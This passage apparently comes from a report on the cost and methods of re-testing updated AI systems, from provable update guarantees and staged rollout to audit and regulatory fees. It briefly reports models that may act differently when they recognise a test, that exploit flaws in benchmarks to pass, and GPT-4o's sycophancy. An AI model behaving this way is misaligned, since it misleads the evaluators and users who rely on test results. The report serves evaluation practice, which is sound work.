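A fixed baseline takes some effort to maintain. If the vendor has retired the old model, the firm has only the answers it saved and cannot try the old version on new cases. If another language model scores the answers, the firm has to score both sets with the same version of that model. When benefit rules change, the firm has to judge old and new answers by the current rules, or a version that correctly follows them will appear worse than the old one.

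### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

For some models, a mathematical proof could replace part of the retesting. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate a region T around a model's current weights. For any weights θ′ within it, the expected score on a chosen measure of error, φ, stays at or below a limit δ:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

In the simplest version, the region T sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The method calculates the worst result that any permitted combination of weights could produce on the test cases, and enlarges T as far as it can while keeping that result acceptable. Developers can then fine-tune the model on any data with any training method, as long as the software moves any weight that passes its limit back into T. They therefore have the guarantee before they know what the next update will be.

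It depends on several assumptions:

- The original model already meets the limit.
- The test cases are an independent random sample of the cases that the guarantee is meant to cover.
- The measure has a fixed minimum and maximum, as accuracy does.

Because the sample is finite, the guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level and needs a margin. With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the margin for accuracy is 3.9 percentage points, so to guarantee 85% accuracy in general, the developers would have to prove at least 88.9% on the sample.

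The models in the experiments were small, or the researchers updated only a small part of them. One network, which recognised handwritten digits, had two convolutional layers and a final layer. In a larger image network, the guarantee covered only the final part, which sorts images into classes. To classify hate speech and the sentiment of reviews, the researchers used fixed commercial language models to turn text into lists of numbers, and updated only a single layer that classified those numbers. They did not fine-tune a whole chatbot under the guarantee. In deeper networks, the worst-case estimate becomes too pessimistic, and the early layers may have almost no room to change.

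The council's firm could perhaps use this method for its output filter, if the filter were a small classifier of that kind. The firm could then retrain the filter on new examples and know that its accuracy on the original kind of draft would stay above the floor. But the guarantee covers only average accuracy, so the filter could still get worse for one group of claimants. The guarantee also would not hold if a new model began to leak personal data in a form missing from the original test cases.

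### Release in stages, monitoring and reversal

Releasing an update to a small share of users limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. If the assistant handles 25,000 letters a month, the firm could use the new version for a random 500 of them (2%). A fault that affects 1 letter in 100 would almost certainly occur at least once, but one that affects 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of occurring before the firm extended the release to everyone. Staged release therefore works poorly for rare faults, even severe ones.

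The firm also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI first tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group of users, but took their approval as a good sign. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends stating, for each condition an operator monitors, the assumption at stake, the signal to measure, the threshold that matters, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. For example, the firm might decide that if caseworkers correct more than 8% of drafts in a day, a named manager must restore the old version within an hour. The survey also warns that a lack of recorded harm may be due to limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

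Reversing an update is harder than switching back to the old model. UL explains that the UN vehicle rules require a car to be able to return to its previous state if an update fails or is interrupted. That requirement covers faulty installations, but a model that installs correctly and then behaves badly may already have done things that the old model cannot undo. If the assistant has sent letters or paid out money, the council has to correct each case. If the new version wrote notes for later sessions, the old version may read and follow them, so the firm has to restore the memory as well as the software.

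### What selective testing can miss

An impact analysis can only select tests for effects that someone expects. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, an analyst who saw the insecure code would probably have chosen programming tests and missed the changes on other subjects. A random sample of other tests might have revealed those changes, but only if the collection included suitable questions. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o, for example, had no questions on sycophancy.

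Old tests also become less informative. A collection of past failures is useful at first, but every version may pass once developers have fixed them. As with reused X-ray images, developers may gradually learn what the tests contain. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a fresh set of cases as well as the permanent one. If the firm runs the baseline on the fresh cases too, it can still make a paired comparison.

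A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. A new version that is better at recognising tests may appear safer than the baseline even if it behaves the same or worse in use. Unannounced checks on real cases would help, since they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that present systems do not game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals.

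Testing the integrated system captures more of the effects that matter, but it also adds the extra variation that Anka Reuel of Stanford warned of. The search software may retrieve different documents, the model may word its draft differently, and one caseworker may be more careful than another. The number of runs needed to detect a given difference rises with the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary. If the full system doubles the standard deviation of a quality score, testers need four times as many runs as they would for the model alone. They may not have time for that many, since outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do.

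## What re-assessment costs and what skipping it costs

Companies rarely publish what they spend on re-testing a changed system. The available figures come from researchers who run benchmarks, from official fee schedules and from rough estimates by people who want more auditing, and each covers only part of the cost.

### Running the tests

An agent works through a benchmark task in many steps, and each step requires at least one paid call to a model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives costs from a public leaderboard for three recent models on five benchmarks. In June 2026, one pass through a benchmark cost between $64 and $2,270. The same 165 tasks cost $122 with one model and $1,305 with another. These figures leave out staff time and repeated runs. The benchmarks measure how well an agent does its job, so a safety review would need further tests.

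*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a project that tests agents on nine benchmarks, covering web browsing, programming, science and customer service. The project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or less than $2 per attempt, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used the project's records to estimate a median cost of about $800 in API fees for testing one agent on most of these benchmarks.

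One run is often not enough. In a customer-service test that Hugging Face cites, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything eight times would raise the project's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Single runs also make it hard to tell agents apart. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) looked at 35 cases where a buyer could pay more for a higher-scoring agent, and in 27 of them the difference in scores could have been due to chance.

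Researchers have found ways to save money on re-assessment, but these methods suit rankings better than safety reviews. Shi and colleagues stop a run once software can predict whether the agent will succeed, which saves 13% to 26% of the steps. In one example, the agent made the correct repair at step 23 of 45. A reviewer who stopped there would miss any damage the agent did in the remaining 22 steps.

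Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. The shorter test still ranks agents well, but it predicts their actual scores much less reliably when the scaffold changes. A reviewer checking a fixed limit needs the actual score. The method also discards the tasks that nearly every agent passes, which a regression test needs to detect when something that used to work has broken.

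### Counting configurations

Suppose a product can run on four versions of a model and has ten optional tools. Each tool is either on or off, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of tools and 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 configurations in total.

At Ndzomga's median of $800, testing each configuration once would cost about $3.3 million, and testing each eight times would cost about $26 million. Adding an eleventh tool would double both figures, and having three possible settings for the output filter would triple them. The vendor would probably release another model before the firm finished testing.

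Nine carefully chosen configurations are enough to test each model version with each tool on and off, and to test each pair of tools together, separately and both switched off. Running all nine once would cost about $7,200. But this guarantees only that each pair appears somewhere in the tests. The agent may never use both tools in a pair during the same task, and some faults occur only when three parts are combined, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

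### Experts, auditors and paperwork

People have to check automated scores, because a model can pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers removed successes that relied on such flaws, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

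Saving on computing could mislead testers in the other direction, by making a dangerous model look safe. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the computing budget for a cyberattack test tenfold, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says it is currently impractical to design the best harness for every combination of task and system.

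Expert testing takes a lot of labour, but developers seldom say what it costs. Before GPT-5's release, a Microsoft team with more than 70 experts spent several weeks trying to make it misbehave, according to a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. Seventy people working full time for three weeks would do about as much work as one person does in four years. When time is short, outside evaluators may decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

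*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates what outside audits of the most capable systems might cost, and stresses that the figures are very uncertain:

- An audit lasting a few weeks to a few months, which relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor, might cost $300,000 to $600,000.
- An audit lasting several months, which also checks that the tested system is the one in use, might cost $1 million or more.
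- Continuous auditing with deep access could cost several million dollars a year.

A company that paid for the cheapest audit after each monthly update would spend at least $3.6 million a year, so continuous auditing might cost no more. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change, but acknowledges that people have not agreed on which changes should count. OpenAI has tried a cheaper arrangement in which outsiders review its methods and evidence without running the tests themselves. These reviewers can point out a missing test but cannot learn what its results would have been.

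FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* sets the fee for a 510(k), the usual application for a device similar to one already on sale, at $28,653 for the year starting October 2026. A 180-day supplement, which covers certain changes to a high-risk device, costs $95,510. Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts. The fees do not include the cost of producing the evidence.

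The paperwork also takes time. In 2004 the FDA estimated 80 hours for each 510(k). Its 2026 estimate, summarised in PolicyRisk's *FDA Asks for Feedback on Premarket Notification Forms Process* (2026), works out at about 29 hours per response, but that average mixes full applications with very short forms. Any figure for a conformity assessment of the uses listed in the EU's AI Act is still a forecast, because the duties do not begin until December 2027.

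### When waiting is the greater danger

When an update fixes a fault, people remain exposed to that fault while reviewers examine the fix, most clearly with security fixes. VentureBeat reports that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time in early tests by two outside firms, and less than 1% of the time within two weeks of patching. If a four-week review had delayed those patches, the model would have stayed easy to attack for longer. But the article covers attacks by testers, so it doesn't show how much harm the delay would have caused.

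To compare the two risks, suppose the council's assistant sends 25,000 letters a month and gives the wrong appeal deadline in 1 of every 500 (these figures are invented). The firm has a repair ready, but a full review would take a month.

- If the firm waits, about 50 more claimants will receive the wrong deadline.
- If it releases the repair at once, there is a 2% chance of a new fault that spoils 1 letter in 100 and takes a month to notice. That would be 250 bad letters, or 5 on average after allowing for the 2% chance.

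Waiting for the review is worse than skipping it if the two kinds of error are equally serious, even if the review would certainly find the new fault. Waiting is better if a letter spoiled by the new fault does more than ten times as much harm as one with the other kind of error, for example by sending a claimant's bank details to a stranger.

The firm could also have caseworkers check every appeal deadline by hand during the review, or have ordinary software insert the deadline instead of the model. The second option is another change to the system, but it is small and it is obvious how to test it. Going back to the last approved version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would not help because that version contains the fault.

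### Whether review favours large firms

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The full 510(k) fee is 2.9% of annual revenue for a firm with $1 million in sales and about 0.003% for one with $1 billion. The reduced fee lowers the small firm's share to 0.7%. A $300,000 audit would take 30% of the small firm's revenue, but it would add 0.6% to the cost of a model that took $50 million to train.

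Small firms made up 51% of those submitting 510(k)s to the FDA and 81% of those seeking approval for new kinds of device through the De Novo process, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. This is evidence against the claim that review shuts small firms out. But the figures cover all medical devices, not just those with AI, and exclude firms that gave up before applying. They also do not show how many updates firms decided were not worth submitting.

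Submission fees also give manufacturers a reason to save up their changes. A manufacturer that needed a new 510(k) for an improvement every three months would pay about $115,000 a year. Combining the year's four improvements into one submission would reduce that to $28,653, but the first improvement would wait nine months. It would also be harder to find the cause of any new fault. A predetermined change control plan avoids this problem for the changes it covers.

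Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance options for small firms that modify AI models, while keeping those firms liable for harm. This would lower the cost of entering the market, but the simplified rules would have to keep the most important tests because simpler compliance would not make a small firm's product any safer.

### What component review costs

Reviewing components separately saves money compared with testing the whole system each time, but it can miss faults that arise only when components are combined, as OpenAI thought had happened with its GPT-4o update. Such a fault harms users, and the developer then has to make an emergency repair and find out which combination caused it.

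It can also be unclear who should pay for harm. Hacker and Holweg treat a customised model's output as the joint product of the original developer and the company that adapted it. In one of their examples, a factory maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date manual and puts a worker in danger. The developer can show that the model summarised the manual correctly. The company that built the assistant can show that the search software found the document it was looking for, and the factory may say that nobody told it to remove old manuals. Hacker and Holweg think the developer generally should not be liable for risks that come only from how a customer uses the model, unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations. The builder and the factory must still settle the remaining liability between them, and perhaps neither had a reason to pay for a test of the whole system beforehand.

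Buyers also repeat one another's work when they cannot see or do not trust the vendor's tests. If 1,000 companies each spend $800 on the same benchmarks after a vendor releases a new model, they spend $800,000 to learn roughly the same thing. Hugging Face describes developers, academics, auditors and journalists paying separately for overlapping tests, and recommends that they publish full records of each run in a common format. Buyers could then spend their money on testing what is specific to their own product, such as the council's letters. The records would need to state the exact configuration, or a buyer could easily rely on results from a different harness.

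### When a vendor retires the old model

A buyer can postpone most re-testing by staying on a dated version of a model, but only until the vendor switches that version off. *Changing AI Models in Validated Workflows* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, compares the retirement policies of four large vendors.

| Vendor | Usual terms | Important exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice | Some general names can move to a newer model without any retirement |
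| OpenAI | At least six months' notice | As little as two weeks for preview models |
| Microsoft Azure | At least 60 days' notice | At least 30 days for previews; the retirement date cannot be extended |
| Google | Most models remain available for at least a year | Some retire 45 days after a replacement appears |

Sixty days contain about 43 working days. If outside testers need 20 of them, the firm has about 23 left to choose a replacement, run its own tests, repair what fails and train the caseworkers. When the sixty days end, the firm can no longer use the old version. If the replacement has failed its tests, the firm must use it anyway, find another vendor or stop the service.

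On Azure, a standard deployment moves to a newer model automatically when the old one retires, unless the customer has opted out, so the customer may end up running a model it has never tested. A deployment with reserved capacity does not move, and it stops working if the customer has done nothing.

Model retirement is a particular problem for regulated products. Azure retires some models from other companies, including Anthropic and Mistral AI, after 12 months, while approval of an AI medical device can take more than a year. A manufacturer could therefore receive approval for a device after the model it uses has been retired. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would then have to maintain the model and fix its security flaws itself. Large customers may also be able to negotiate more time. IntuitionLabs notes that OpenAI's enterprise customers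 may be able to reserve capacity beyond a shutdown date.

A firm that cannot negotiate can start testing the replacement as soon as the vendor releases it, without waiting for a retirement notice. If several of its products use the same model, it has to plan to test them all in the same few weeks.

### A rule for deciding

A full review is worth its extra cost if that cost is less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

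C < p × d × L

Here C is the extra cost of the full review over the testing the firm would otherwise do, p is the chance that the change has introduced a serious fault, d is how much the full review raises the chance of catching that fault before release, and L is the loss if the fault reaches users.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a serious fault that would cause a $50 million loss. Selective tests would catch the fault 50% of the time and a full review 90% of the time, a difference of 40 percentage points. The extra testing is therefore worth at most 0.02 × 0.40 × $50 million = $400,000.

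If a full review delays a repair, the harm from waiting also belongs in C. Four extra weeks at $50,000 of harm a week add up to $200,000, which uses up half of the $400,000.

The next table applies the rule to three products, again with invented figures.

| Changed product | Chance of a serious fault | Added chance of catching it | Loss | Most the extra review is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing aid | 5% | 20 points | $100,000 | $1,000 |
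| Hospital tool | 1% | 30 points | $20 million | $60,000 |
| Weapon | 2% | 50 points | $500 million | $5 million |

The writing aid justifies little more than one pass through a set of benchmarks, even though it is the most likely to have a fault. The hospital tool justifies a lot of extra testing, but not a $300,000 outside audit. The weapon's review may run out of time or suitable test cases before it runs out of money.

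These answers depend heavily on p, which firms seldom know. If the chance of a fault in the hospital tool could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the limit could be $6,000 or $300,000 or any amount in between. Experience with one product narrows this range very slowly. Even if OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o were comparable and only the sycophantic one was faulty, one failure in five is consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 72%.

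The added chance of catching a fault is easier to study. A firm can plant known faults in a copy of its system, such as a wrong benefit rate or a hidden instruction in a document, and count how many each set of tests finds. This count probably overstates how well the tests work, because people plant the kinds of fault they already have in mind. The added chance can also be zero, as it would have been if OpenAI had repeated its old release tests to look for sycophancy.

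The rule's answer also depends on whose losses count. If the firm behind the council's assistant would bear only a tenth of a $50 million loss, and claimants and the council would bear the rest, the firm's limit falls from $400,000 to $40,000. A regulator that counts everyone's losses would want ten times as much spent on review.

Losses spread across many buyers create a similar gap, and here the rule favours component review. Suppose a fault in a widely used model would cost each of 1,000 buyers $50,000. With the same 2% and 40 points, each buyer could justify only $400 of extra testing, half of Ndzomga's median for a single agent. Together they could justify $400,000. One thorough vendor test whose results every buyer can use would be much better than 1,000 inadequate ones. It would not find faults that depend on one buyer's tools or documents, so each buyer would still have to test for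 those.

Some losses are hard to express in money. Pricing a wrongful eviction or a civilian's death depends on contested moral judgements, and an average can hide that the same group bears most of the harm. Hacker and Holweg use an engineering method called *failure mode and effects analysis*, which ranks possible faults by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A firm can use this ranking to decide what to test first without putting a price on a life, although the ranking does not show when to stop testing. A cost calculation also cannot override a legal duty. If a modification makes a weapon legally new, a state bound by Article 36 has to review it even if the review costs more than the expected loss.
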